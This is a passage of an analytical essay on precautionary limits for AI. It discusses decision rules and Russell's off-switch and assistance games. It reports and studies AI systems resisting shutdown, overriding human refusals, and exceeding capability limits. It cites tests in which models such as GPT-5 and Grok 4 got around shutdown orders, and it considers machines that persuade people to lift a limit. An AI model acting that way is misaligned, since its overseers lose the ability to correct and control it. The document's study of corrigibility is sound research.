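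A common reply is that Sunstein criticizes an easily refuted version of the principle, in which any risk is enough to trigger it and the risks of acting and not acting are about equal. If only a possible catastrophe can trigger the principle, most of the conflicts disappear, since delaying a cancer drug is terrible for patients but does not threaten humanity's survival. Sunstein's objection still applies if a limit could itself lead to catastrophe, as in Amodei's warning that a halt might let authoritarian states build superintelligence first. People then have to compare how likely the two catastrophes are, though a precautionary rule was supposed to make such estimates unnecessary.

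In 2002, the philosopher Neil Manson raised a related problem by comparing Pascal's wager to a "catastrophe principle", under which the mere possibility of a catastrophe is enough to demand a remedy. Pascal argued that people should believe in God because even a small chance of infinite reward outweighs any earthly sacrifice. Critics reply that one can also imagine a god who punishes believers, so the same reasoning supports disbelief. Similarly, one can imagine that superintelligence kills everyone, or that an asteroid kills everyone because nobody built a superintelligence to deflect it. If imagining a catastrophe is enough to demand a remedy, the principle requires people both to build superintelligence and not to build it.

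The precautionary principle could require a scientifically plausible mechanism for harm, so that a bare possibility would not be enough to trigger it. The case for limiting AI can offer such a mechanism. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) summarizes Bostrom's argument that an AI with almost any goal would have reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both would help it reach the goal. One can dispute how likely this is, but it is much more than a bare possibility. However, as Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, a precaution may itself have dangers that meet the same standard of evidence, and the principle would then recommend both for and against it.

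*The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* (Peterson, 2006) offers two mathematical proofs that no version of the principle can be a reasonable rule for choosing between actions that may be fatal. *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* (Boyer-Kassem, 2017) explains the more powerful proof as a conflict between four assumptions.

- *Precaution.* If one act is sufficiently more likely than another to have a fatal outcome, people should prefer the other. This applies only if the fatal outcomes are equally bad and not negligibly unlikely.
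- *Trade-offs.* If an act gets worse because its best outcomes become less likely, some reduction in the chance of a fatal outcome would exactly make up for it.
- *Dominance.* If one act turns out at least as well as another whatever happens, people should not prefer the other.
- *Ordering.* People can rank all the acts consistently.

Suppose a company can develop AI boldly or carefully, and the careful plan has a smaller chance of causing a catastrophe but also a smaller chance of curing cancer. If people accept trade-offs, some version of the careful plan is exactly as good as the bold one. If they accept precaution, the careful plan is better as long as it is sufficiently safer. These two principles conflict because the same plan can't be both better than the bold one and exactly as good.

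The proof therefore works only against someone who accepts trade-offs, and Boyer-Kassem thinks defenders of precaution should not, because the principle holds that some outcomes are too bad for ordinary benefits to outweigh. Boyer-Kassem adds that Peterson's framework requires people to list the possible outcomes in advance, but precaution may matter most when they cannot. For example, the damage chlorofluorocarbons did to the ozone layer came as a surprise.

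The philosopher Rush Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) shows that versions of both proofs survive when people cannot compare every pair of outcomes by likelihood or by value. One of these results depends on a version of precaution in which two acts with the same chance of catastrophe are equally acceptable, whatever their benefits. A defender of precaution could easily drop that condition and use benefits to break ties. Stefánsson's *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (2018) identifies the harder problem of reconciling precaution with any trade-offs at all between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Someone who refuses all such trade-offs would have to give up every benefit of AI, including the cures, for any appreciable reduction in the risk of extinction. Most people would not go that far, so they need a rule for when to put safety first.

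### Two repairs

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed such a rule in 2006. He started from maximin, the rule that people should choose the option with the least bad worst case. As a general rule, this is far too cautious. Suppose one option pays 7 or 6 depending on how things turn out, and another pays 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because 6 is more than 5, even if there is a 99% chance that the second would pay 15. Gardiner therefore restricted maximin to decisions that meet four conditions, the first three adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls:

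1. People do not know the probabilities, or have only very insecure estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

Superintelligence arguably meets three of Gardiner's conditions, because estimates of the risk are personal judgments, extinction is unacceptable, and many experts consider it a realistic outcome. The second condition, that decision-makers care little about the potential gains, is much more doubtful. A healthy person in a rich country might be content with life as it is, but patients with incurable diseases and people in poor countries who lack basic medicine care a great deal about what AI might achieve. Whether Gardiner's rule applies to AI therefore depends largely on whose view of the gains counts.

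Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, thinks the conditions make the rule nearly trivial because they restrict it to precautions that are certain to prevent a catastrophe at minimal cost, which almost any sensible rule would recommend. Real decisions are usually harder. A limit on AI could be expensive, and nobody can guarantee that it would work.

Steel's version starts from the principle that uncertainty should not be a reason for inaction in the face of serious threats. To apply it, people specify a harm, a standard of evidence and a precaution, then use two tests to check that the precaution is proportional to the threat. The consistency test requires that the rule that justifies a precaution does not also recommend against it. A war to prevent a possible attack would fail this test if the war were likely to cause the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. The efficiency test requires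 people to choose the least costly precaution among those that pass the consistency test.

Suppose the rule is that people should stop any activity that has a plausible mechanism for causing human extinction. A ban on superintelligence would pass the consistency test if countries could enforce it peacefully. It would fail if enforcing it carried a plausible risk of nuclear war, or if it pushed development into secret projects with worse safety. If a conditional limit would protect people equally well, it would be preferable to a ban under the efficiency test because it gives up fewer benefits. These tests make Steel's version more useful than a bare instruction to be careful, but people still have to choose the standard of evidence and predict how rivals will respond to a limit.

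### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Aligning a very powerful AI is easy with a probability of 0.7 and hard with a probability of 0.3. Developers could build it now or accept a conditional limit that delays it until they have safety evidence. Governments could also ban it, and rivals might obey or evade the ban. A payoff of 0 means life without the AI, and −1000 means a catastrophe.

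| Policy | Alignment is easy (0.7) | Alignment is hard (0.3) | Expected value | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 100 | −1000 | −230 | −1000 |
| Conditional limit | 80 | −100 | 26 | −100 |
| Ban that holds | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ban that rivals evade | 0 | −1000 | −300 | −1000 |

The expected value is the average of the payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. For the conditional limit, it is 0.7 × 80 + 0.3 × (−100) = 26.

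If a ban would hold, maximin and expected value lead to different choices. The ban is best under maximin because its worst case has a value of 0. The conditional limit has the highest expected value because it keeps most of the benefits if alignment is easy. If rivals would evade the ban, the conditional limit is best under both rules. An evaded ban is worse than building now because it gives up the benefits without removing the danger.

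A third rule, minimax regret, measures how far each option falls short of the best that people could have done in the circumstances, and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the ban would hold, it ties with the conditional limit, each with a largest shortfall of 100. The ban falls short by that much when alignment is easy and people miss the benefits, and the conditional limit does when alignment is hard. If the ban would leak, the rule picks the conditional limit, whose largest shortfall is 20, compared with 900 for each of the other two options.

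Building now has a higher expected value than the conditional limit only if the chance that alignment is hard is below about 2%. A ban that holds is better than the conditional limit if that chance is above about 44%. Even then, the case for a ban depends on enforcement. If alignment has a 60% chance of being hard, the conditional limit has an expected value of −28, and a ban is better only if the chance that rivals evade it is below about 5%.

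The example favors the conditional limit by assuming that rivals obey it. They might be more willing to obey a limit that eventually lets them sell AI than to obey a ban. But if they evaded the limit too, and a hard alignment problem then led to the full −1000, the limit's expected value would fall to −244, slightly worse than building now. The case for a conditional limit therefore depends on it being easier to enforce than a ban.

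### Risks that add up

The example treats building AI as a single decision, but companies release one model after another, and a small risk can become a large one if people keep taking it. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a writer on probability and former trader, made this the basis of a precautionary rule in 2014 with several co-authors. They were concerned with ruin, a loss from which nobody can recover. Suppose a gambler repeatedly stakes everything on a coin flip that triples the money on heads and loses it all on tails. Each flip returns 1.5 times the stake on average, but after ten flips the chance of having any money left is 1 in 1,024.

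If each step has an independent probability *p* of ruin, the chance of surviving *n* steps is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For example, if each new frontier model had a 1% chance of ending civilization, the chance of surviving a hundred of them would be about 37%. Averages can be misleading here, because ruin wipes out the gains from earlier steps.

The argument holds only if the risk per step stays substantial. If the first model had a 1% risk and each later model had half the risk of the one before, the total would never reach 2%. Slowing down would therefore be valuable if it made each step safer, but would achieve little if companies took the same dangerous steps later.

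Taleb and his co-authors also confined their rule to harms that can spread through a whole system, and left local harms to ordinary risk management. People who accept this distinction can still disagree about where a technology falls. The group classed genetically modified crops as a ruinous risk, a view many scientists reject. When the Supreme Court of the Philippines invoked precaution against such crops, critics called the decision anti-science, according to *What philosophy can tell us about dealing with uncertainty*. AI is a more plausible candidate for the rule, since people can copy software around the world in minutes, but applying it requires evidence that a failure could be both global and permanent.

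Kate Vredenburgh, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, argues in *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle* that the precautionary principle doesn't tell decision-makers how many choices to consider together. Suppose regulators intervene when the risk of extinction reaches 1%, and each new model adds 0.1%. No single model would trigger the rule, but fifty together would carry a risk of nearly 5%. Vredenburgh adds that, for a single model, the principle may even favor release, because the benefits are significant and the added risk is tiny.

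The problem is worse for accumulative AI risks. Vredenburgh takes this term from Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes decisive risks, in which a sudden event such as a nuclear war causes the catastrophe, from accumulative risks, in which many small changes gradually weaken society until some shock brings it down. A financial crisis builds up this way. Banks can run down their reserves for years without trouble because they can borrow from each other, and then a shock exposes all of them at once. AI could create a similar weakness if hospitals, markets and armies all came to depend on it. There might be no early accident to warn people, so Vredenburgh suggests something like the stress tests that central banks use to check whether banks could withstand a shock.

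Vredenburgh is pessimistic that politicians will consider AI decisions together, given their record on climate change. The alternative of letting companies release risky models in the hope that an accident persuades the public to support a ban would also be hard to defend. A regulator who did this on purpose would be using the victims as a means to protect everyone else. The accident would have to be bad enough to change people's minds without ending civilization.

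The scope problem is a serious objection to judging models one at a time, but a weaker objection to a general limit. Fisheries regulators set a total catch for the year and divide it up, rather than judging whether each additional boat would wipe out the cod. AI regulators could likewise set a ceiling on capability, or on the total risk that all developers together may impose. They would then need to estimate how much risk each model adds, and such estimates are much less reliable than counts of fish.

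### Precaution in international law

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction. They claim that the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law and that it covers any existential risk, not just damage to the environment. They also think the right to life in human rights law requires states to protect people actively as well as refrain from killing them. Finally, they argue that experts disagree about the size of the extinction risk from AI but generally accept that it is above zero.

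If Druzin and colleagues are right, campaigners would not need a new treaty to establish a duty to act. In early 2025, they found that existing rules did not address extinction directly. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, bans systems that pose an "unacceptable risk" and requires a way to stop high-risk ones, but it does not mention the danger to humanity as a whole.

The legal status of the principle is a weak point in the argument. European Union treaties require environmental policy to follow it, but the American government has long refused to recognize a universal version. Sunstein quotes the American official John Graham, who compared the idea to a unicorn in 2002. Principle 15 is also about the environment, and asks states to act only "according to their capabilities". Extending it to AI is reasonable, but a government that dislikes the conclusion can deny that it agreed to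 any such rule.

The right to life also gives some support to the case against limiting AI, because patients whose treatment is delayed by a limit have that right too. A court would therefore face Sunstein's problem of risks on both sides. A duty to address every risk above zero would also run into Manson's objection. The argument for limits is more persuasive as a claim that states may not ignore a credible threat of extinction. Even then, states could choose between a ban, a conditional limit and stricter testing.

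### The Collingridge dilemma

Whatever rule governments choose, they also have to decide when to apply it, and the Collingridge dilemma makes the timing hard. Early on, governments know too little about a technology's effects, and by the time they know more, the technology is hard to control because companies have invested in it and customers have organized their lives around it. For example, planning cities around public transport would have been much easier before millions of people bought cars and moved to suburbs, but few people then knew what cars would do to cities.

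Both problems affect AI. Amodei's view that a pause in 2023 would have taught researchers little illustrates the information problem. The power problem would arise if banks and hospitals could no longer manage without powerful AI systems, or if the makers of those systems had become rich enough to block new laws. A superintelligent system might itself resist control.

Precaution deals with Collingridge's dilemma by accepting that people will act before they have full information. Collingridge instead recommended developing technologies in small steps, spreading decisions among many people and avoiding designs that are hard to alter, so that people could learn from mistakes while the harm was still small. Like More's proactionary principle, this approach works only when people can recover from their mistakes. Nobody can withdraw an AI that has escaped human control, or a model whose weights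 other people have already downloaded.

Governments can reduce the dilemma by creating the power to stop a technology before they decide whether to use it. They need little information about future AI to set up inspections of large data centers, require developers to report training runs, or give a regulator the legal authority to halt one. These powers cost little compared with a halt and are much easier to create before an industry becomes entrenched. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Alan Randall argues that people should need less evidence to adopt a precaution if it is likely to reveal more about the threat. This argument favors a conditional limit, which gives developers an incentive to find out whether their systems are safe, over a ban that ends the research.

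Early limits can also become hard to remove. Companies that have already met a costly requirement may lobby to keep it because it shuts out new competitors, and officials may be reluctant to repeal rules their jobs depend on. Scheduled reviews would make this less likely, but they would also give opponents regular chances to remove a limit that was still needed.

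## How an AI built to serve human preferences would treat a limit

Governments would impose most limits on the people who build AI. As AI systems do more of that work, whether a limit holds will also depend on how those systems behave. An AI that runs a company's experiments might be able to start a training run above a legal ceiling, or improve itself without asking anyone. Stuart Russell and his colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, have worked out how to design an AI that would ask first, and under what conditions it would stop asking.

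### Russell's three principles

Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a "standard model" that most AI researchers have followed, in which people give a machine an objective and the machine finds the best way to achieve it. Russell argues that this cannot work for very capable machines in the real world, because people can rarely specify everything they want. For example, social media companies told their algorithms to maximize clicks, and Russell thinks the algorithms learned to make users more predictable as well as to show them what they liked. Bostrom argued that a more capable machine with a badly chosen objective would also have a reason to resist being switched off.

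Russell proposes three principles for a different kind of machine:

1. Its only goal is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. It starts out uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Its ultimate source of information about them is what people do.

Russell and his colleagues express these principles mathematically as an assistance game. In the simplest version, a human and a machine share a payoff, but only the human knows what produces it. The machine starts with a prior, which is a set of probabilities for what the human might want, and revises it as it watches the human act. The human may behave differently because the machine is watching, for example by demonstrating a task slowly to teach the machine.

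### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small assistance game to study whether a machine would let people switch it off. The machine is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act without asking, which includes disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by proposing the action and letting the human approve it or switch the machine off.

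Suppose the human knows *U* and always chooses rationally, approving the action if *U* is positive and refusing if it is negative. The three choices then have these values, with E[ ] standing for expected value:

- Acting is worth E[*U*].
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the human approves the good actions and turns the bad ones into 0.

Whatever *U* turns out to be, max(*U*, 0) is at least as large as *U* and at least as large as 0. Its average must therefore be at least as large as the better of the other two choices:

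E[max(*U*, 0)] ≥ max(E[*U*], 0)

Deferring is strictly better whenever the machine thinks *U* could be either positive or negative. This holds even if the machine is almost sure the action is good, because a rational human would stop it only if the action were bad.

For example, suppose *U* is +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2, and deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in five, they approve the good action 80% of the time and the bad one 20% of the time. Deferring is then worth 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2, which is still the best choice.

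| | Act | Switch off | Defer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine unsure, human never errs | −2 | 0 | 6 |
| Machine unsure, human errs one time in five | −2 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Machine certain that *U* is +10, human errs one time in five | 10 | 0 | 8 |

In the last row, however, the machine is certain the action is worth +10 and expects the human to block it one time in five for no good reason, so it overrides the human.

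A machine is sometimes right not to defer to a human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also show that if a machine's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve with average *μ* and variance *σ*², the advantage of deferring is *σ*² × *R* − |*μ*| × *C*. Here *R* measures how much more likely the human is to approve an action as it gets better, and *C* is the chance that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term shrinks as the machine becomes more certain, and if the human makes mistakes, the second term eventually exceeds it.

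### Going beyond a limit

The same game can describe a limit if "act" means exceeding it, "switch off" means staying within it, and "defer" means asking permission. A machine unsure whether people would benefit from a larger training run would ask before starting one. Nobody would have to write the limit into the machine, and it would also ask about things no law mentions if it suspected people might object.

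However, the machine's restraint comes from its uncertainty, and may fade as it learns. Let *p* be the probability it gives to the good outcome in the example. If the human errs one time in five, acting is worth 30*p* − 20 and deferring is worth 12*p* − 4, so the machine stops asking once *p* is above 8/9, or about 89%. At 60% it asks permission. If it sees many similar training runs turn out well and its estimate rises to 95%, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring only 7.4, so it exceeds the limit without asking.

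The machine keeps asking for longer when the human's judgment is better. If the human errs one time in a hundred instead of one time in five, the machine asks until it is about 99.5% sure, rather than 89%. A larger possible loss has a similar effect. If the bad outcome is −1000 instead of −20, the machine keeps asking a human who errs one time in five until it is about 99.75% sure.

People set a precautionary limit on AI to avoid a very large loss, which gives a machine more reason to respect it. But they set it before they know how dangerous the technology is, and the proof assumes that the human knows *U*. If regulators are guessing, their refusal is weak evidence that going beyond the limit would be harmful, and a machine that accounts for this has less reason to respect the limit.

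Designers could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this gives it more reason to defer but makes it less useful, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from.

The machine also gets only one turn in the original game. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (CIRL is an older name for assistance games) extends the game to 100 rounds with two actions, one worth −1 and the other worth +1. If the machine proposes the first and the human tells it to shut down, it does better to stay on, do nothing for a round and then propose the second. If the human can also say "wait", the machine can drop the bad proposal without shutting down, and the problem goes away. But asking for approval takes up people's time, so the best plan would sometimes skip it.

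The disobedient machines in these examples usually paused or did something cautious instead of carrying out the plan the human had refused. This is reassuring for a household robot but less so for a limit on AI capability, because a machine forbidden to start one training run might look for another way to reach the same capability.

### When the machine is wrong

The theorem also assumes that the machine has the right picture of what people might want. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example of what could happen if it doesn't. A bold action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a cautious action is worth 1. There is a 10% chance that a programmer's sign error makes the machine count the loss of 50 as a gain of 54. The faulty machine then prefers the bold action whatever it learns and whatever the human orders. People lose 50 in 5% of cases, an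 average loss of 2.5, which is more than the most they could ever gain. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty machine has no reason to obey it.

Carey's machine doesn't contradict the theorem, because its beliefs break the theorem's assumptions. But people want an off switch or a limit largely in case they have built the machine wrongly, and a restraint that works only in a correctly built machine would not protect them then.

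*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) makes a similar point with much smaller errors. A digital assistant called Rob is 90% sure that its owner, Alice, would like a certain hotel. It estimates that booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. Because the difference is so small, Rob books without asking if it puts the chance of a misleading answer from Alice above about 1.2%. Neth accepts that this is sensible if Rob's prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was meant partly to avoid having to give the machine exactly the right goals, and designers might find it just as hard to give it the right prior.

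Neth adds that a machine giving special weight to worst cases may avoid information because the information could be misleading. Designers might well choose such a machine for safety, but it could have less reason to consult people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, raise a broader objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it with a machine that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favorite color but is unsure which color that is. The machine achieves its goal better by resisting shutdown, finding out that people like red, and making red paperclips than by letting people switch it off and pursue their preferences themselves. Uncertainty gives a machine a reason to learn from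 people, but once it has learned everything it thinks worth learning, it has no further reason to defer. A machine that foresees this may resist from the start.

Russell replied that continuing to observe people is an action they might object to, for instance if it used scarce resources, so the machine would ask permission unless it was sure that observing was harmless. He also argued that the machine would become certain of a terrible goal only if its prior had ruled out the right one. If its final picture of human preferences were wrong by only 0.1%, he thought, people would probably still do far better with its help than without it.

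Yudkowsky answered that a machine stops learning when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which may happen long before it is certain. He also expects every learning rule that anyone can currently write down to end up far from what people want.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides disagree mainly about whether the machine could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody could correct. Carey's example of a sign error suggests that it could, and that an ordinary programming mistake might be enough. The example does not show how likely this is, and Russell is right that a machine with a broad prior would be much safer than one with a fixed goal. Even so, the objection is strong enough that people shouldn't rely on a machine's uncertainty alone to keep it within a limit.

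The approach is also difficult to implement because developers train modern AI by rewarding good outputs, which leaves no obvious place for a prior over human preferences. Russell replies that this is true only of systems based purely on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with methods that are easier to program.

### When the machine knows more than people do

Even a well-built machine might not ask a perfectly rational human if each of them has information that the other lacks. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give the example of an assistant that has to delete some files. The assistant can see whether its code is for old or new computers, and the human can see which kind of computer it is. All four combinations are equally likely, and they have these values:

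| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| New computer | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the human's best policy is to approve only on a new computer, and the average payoff is 1. The average payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without asking, since the worst result of running old code is harmless. So the best assistant sometimes acts without permission, even though both parties want the same thing and neither makes mistakes.

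Garber and colleagues prove that a machine loses nothing by always deferring to a human who knows everything it knows, and that it never needs to defer if it knows everything the human knows. This is a problem for a limit on advanced AI, because a system running an AI company's research might know much more about that research than the regulators. Regulators can improve their position by demanding more information, and better information never lowers the best payoff the human and machine can achieve together. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which telling the human more, or letting the human and machine exchange a few messages, makes the best machine defer less often. Leaving the decision to the human is guaranteed to lose nothing only if the human is told everything the machine knows.

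*Human Control* (2023) gives conditions sufficient for an assistance-game machine to shut down when it should. Two of these conditions are that people never request an unnecessary shutdown and that the machine knows what they have observed. Real regulators are unlikely to meet the first, and the machine might not meet the second.

### Three ways a limit can bind a machine

A machine may stay within a limit because people want it to, because its designers made the limit a fixed constraint, or because somebody outside the machine enforces it.

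The machines in the off-switch game belong to the first group. This kind of restraint is flexible, because if people change their minds about a ceiling, the machine changes its behavior without reprogramming. But the restraint lasts only as long as the machine thinks obeying serves people better than overruling them.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) explains why a large penalty for disobeying is not enough to make a machine accept shutdown. If the penalty is 100 and each task is worth 10, the machine will disobey once doing so lets it finish more than ten extra tasks. The paper proposes a strict ranking instead. The machine first compares its options by whether they obey a shutdown order, and compares their usefulness only to break ties, so no gain in usefulness can justify disobeying. *Core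 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a related proof that no single reward can produce all the standard features of a machine that accepts correction, and also recommends ranking safety above the task.

Designers would have to build in this ranking directly. Benavoli and colleagues show that if a machine learns from examples that don't record whether the human wanted a shutdown, it may learn to prefer whichever outcome was more common. Putting the rule in the machine's instructions may not work either. They describe tests in which models including GPT-5 and Grok 4 sometimes got around a shutdown to finish a task. Most of the models resisted more often when the order to allow shutdown was in the developer's instructions, which are supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's.

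Strict rankings also work badly when a rule is vague or its consequences are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a machine that ranked "do not kill" above everything else might refuse to drive at all. A precise rule such as "do not use more than a stated amount of training compute" is a much better candidate for a fixed constraint than a vague one such as "do not become dangerously capable".

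A machine may also obey a constraint while avoiding the situations in which it applies. Carey gave the faulty machine a hard-coded rule to shut down on command, which restored a positive result until the machine became able to avoid situations in which people could give the command. Giving the machine exactly the reward it would lose by shutting down did not reliably solve this, because even a tiny benefit from avoiding the switch, such as reusing its parts, was enough to make the machine avoid it. Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module that engineers can check thoroughly, in a machine with a slight incentive to keep it. For a limit on capability, the module would also have to cover any other systems that the machine builds.

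*The Veto Variable* (2026) describes another proposal, from the philosopher Elliott Thornley, for a machine that has no preference about how long it runs. Such a machine would have no reason to resist being shut down, even if it were certain of its goals.

An example based on the off-switch game shows when it is worth having a fixed constraint that makes a machine ask people before going beyond a limit. Suppose the machine is certain that going beyond the limit is worth +10, and people are wrong one time in five. If the machine is right, making it ask loses 2 on average. If it is wrong and the true value is −20, making it ask saves 16 on average, because people would allow the mistake only one time in five. People should therefore prefer the constraint if they think there is more than a one in nine chance that the machine is wrong. If the possible loss is 1000, a chance of about one in 400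 is enough. Since little is known about how reliable very capable machines are, this is a strong argument for fixed constraints on actions that might be catastrophic, but a weak one for constraints on everyday decisions, where mistakes do little harm and constant requests for permission would be a nuisance.

Outside enforcement does not depend on how the machine works. Inspectors can check data centers, and an electricity company can cut off their power. Outside enforcement also covers machines built by careless or malicious people, which the other two methods do not. But enforcers must notice a violation and be able to stop it, which gets harder as machines become more capable. Russell thinks enforcing rules for beneficial AI will be difficult, given how badly people have done at containing malicious software.

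### Whose preferences count?

The off-switch game models only one human, but people disagree about whether to limit AI. A machine that serves many people needs some rule for combining their preferences.

*Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020) mentions two common rules, maximizing the total benefit and doing the best for whoever is worst off. Suppose going beyond a limit would be worth +10 to each of 60 people and −12 to each of 40 others. The total is 600 − 480 = +120, so a machine that followed the first rule would go ahead. A machine that followed the second would stay within the limit, because going beyond it would leave 40 people worse off. The machine's designers would therefore settle the dispute by choosing the rule, before the machine had learned anything about anyone's preferences.

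People might also misrepresent what they want. If each of the 40 opponents claimed to lose 16 instead of 12, the total would fall to −40 and the machine would stay within the limit. The supporters could then exaggerate too. Fickinger and colleagues adapted a theorem from voting theory to show that when people's own actions matter little compared with the machine's, almost any rule gives somebody a reason to mislead it. Among rules that involve no chance, the exceptions are those that let one person decide and those that allow only two outcomes. A yes-or-no vote on a limit would avoid the problem, but a choice between many possible ceilings generally would not.

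People are more honest when lying leaves them worse off. In a second paper, *Multi-Principal Assistance Games: Definition and Collegial Mechanisms* (2020), Fickinger, Critch and colleagues show that if people have to earn a large enough share of their rewards through their own work, the work reveals what they really want. This would not reveal much about whether people want a limit on AI, because one person's behavior has almost no effect on whether companies go beyond it. Someone who uses AI every day might still want a limit, just as a driver might want stricter rules on exhaust fumes.

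People who want the same things may still disagree about a limit because they expect different results. In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) imagine that Alice and Bob have a robot that will divide a cake between them. Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. They could agree that Alice gets the whole cake if it is red and Bob gets it if it is green. Each would then expect 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. Critch and Russell prove that a machine that serves such people efficiently must give more weight over time to those whose predictions come true.

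Optimists and pessimists about AI could make a similar deal, in which a limit becomes stricter if certain warning signs appear and looser if they do not. Both sides might accept this because each would expect its own predictions to be right. The deal resembles a conditional limit, which is a point in favor of that kind of limit. But the pessimists would not benefit from being right if the first warning sign were the catastrophe itself. It also seems unfair for a machine to give less weight to people's interests because they made bad predictions.

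Some people may have no settled preference to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain which set of preferences a person has but assumes that the person has one. This assumption is false if nobody can measure safety and medical progress on a common scale. Benavoli and colleagues show that the mistake would give the machine less reason to defer. People forced to choose between options they cannot compare may answer differently on different days, and the machine would take this for bad judgment. They recommend letting people say that they cannot compare the options.

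A capable machine might also change people's preferences. Russell lists as an open problem how to ensure that AI systems have no incentive to make those preferences easier to satisfy. A machine that needed permission to go beyond a limit could try to get it by persuading people that the limit was a mistake. The machine might be right, but regulators would be wise to rely on evidence from other sources.

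## Whether well-designed AI would still need a limit

Several writers think AI would still need a limit even if designers made systems that reliably served their users or humanity as a whole. The limit would be pointless if bad goals were the only danger, but these writers also worry about how companies compete, how safety measures affect developers, what AI might discover, how little people might understand it, and how easily any single safeguard can fail.

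### Russell's position

Russell designs beneficial machines, but he also supports limits on AI. He has long doubted that anyone can control AI research itself. In a 2015 interview, which Pueyo quotes in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), Russell said that regulators of nuclear weapons deal with objects and materials, while regulators of AI would face "a bewildering variety of software that we cannot yet describe". In *Human Compatible* (2019), he added that researchers advance general AI largely by solving mathematical problems on whiteboards. Nobody knows in advance which ideas to forbid, and he doubted that a ban on them would work.

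Russell nevertheless signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, which asked AI companies to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, for at least six months. He also signed the institute's 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence, describing the proposal as a demand for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

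These positions are compatible because training runs need scarce, specialized chips, which makes them easier to control than ideas. Russell's designs could also provide some of the safety evidence needed to lift a conditional limit.

Russell also accepts that AI could cause harms for which no one institution is primarily responsible. He and Andrew Critch include such harms in *TASRA* (2023), their classification of large-scale risks from AI. Redesigning one company's AI would not prevent them. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo describes how such a harm could arise even after engineers have solved alignment.

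### Competition between companies

In Pueyo's thought experiment, superintelligent systems run companies in an economy with very few rules. Each system pursues its own company's success, though nobody programs it to harm people, and competition determines which companies come to dominate.

Pueyo assumes that a company's growth depends heavily on the earnings it keeps. For all companies together, he writes these as:

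*RE* = *F* − *wL* − (*i* + *δ*)*K* − *g*

*F* is the value of what companies produce, *wL* is wages, *iK* is payments to owners, *δK* is wear and tear on equipment, and *g* is taxes. Companies that raise *F* or shrink the other terms grow faster, so they gradually make up more of the economy. If one company reinvests everything and grows by 10% a year, while another of the same size pays out half its earnings and grows by 5%, the first will be about ten times as large as the second after 50 years.

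Pueyo imagines this process continuing with almost nothing to stop it:

- *Wages* fall to the minimum that people need to survive and work, or to zero if machines replace them. Skillful advertising may also leave people addicted to buying things and to working.
- *Payments to owners* fall toward zero, because companies that belong to nobody, or only to each other, outgrow those that pay dividends.
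- *Taxes* pay for a government whose main role is to serve markets.
- *Nature* suffers even though companies use resources very efficiently, because they keep expanding.

Companies would end up producing mainly for one another, and even the rich would lose. Pueyo finds some hope in this, since it gives powerful people a reason to support change.

One could object that these machines aren't beneficial because they serve companies rather than people, and that a beneficial AI would refuse to impoverish everyone. But a company that used such an AI would grow more slowly than a ruthless competitor, so the objection holds only if all companies use beneficial AI or the law restrains those that don't.

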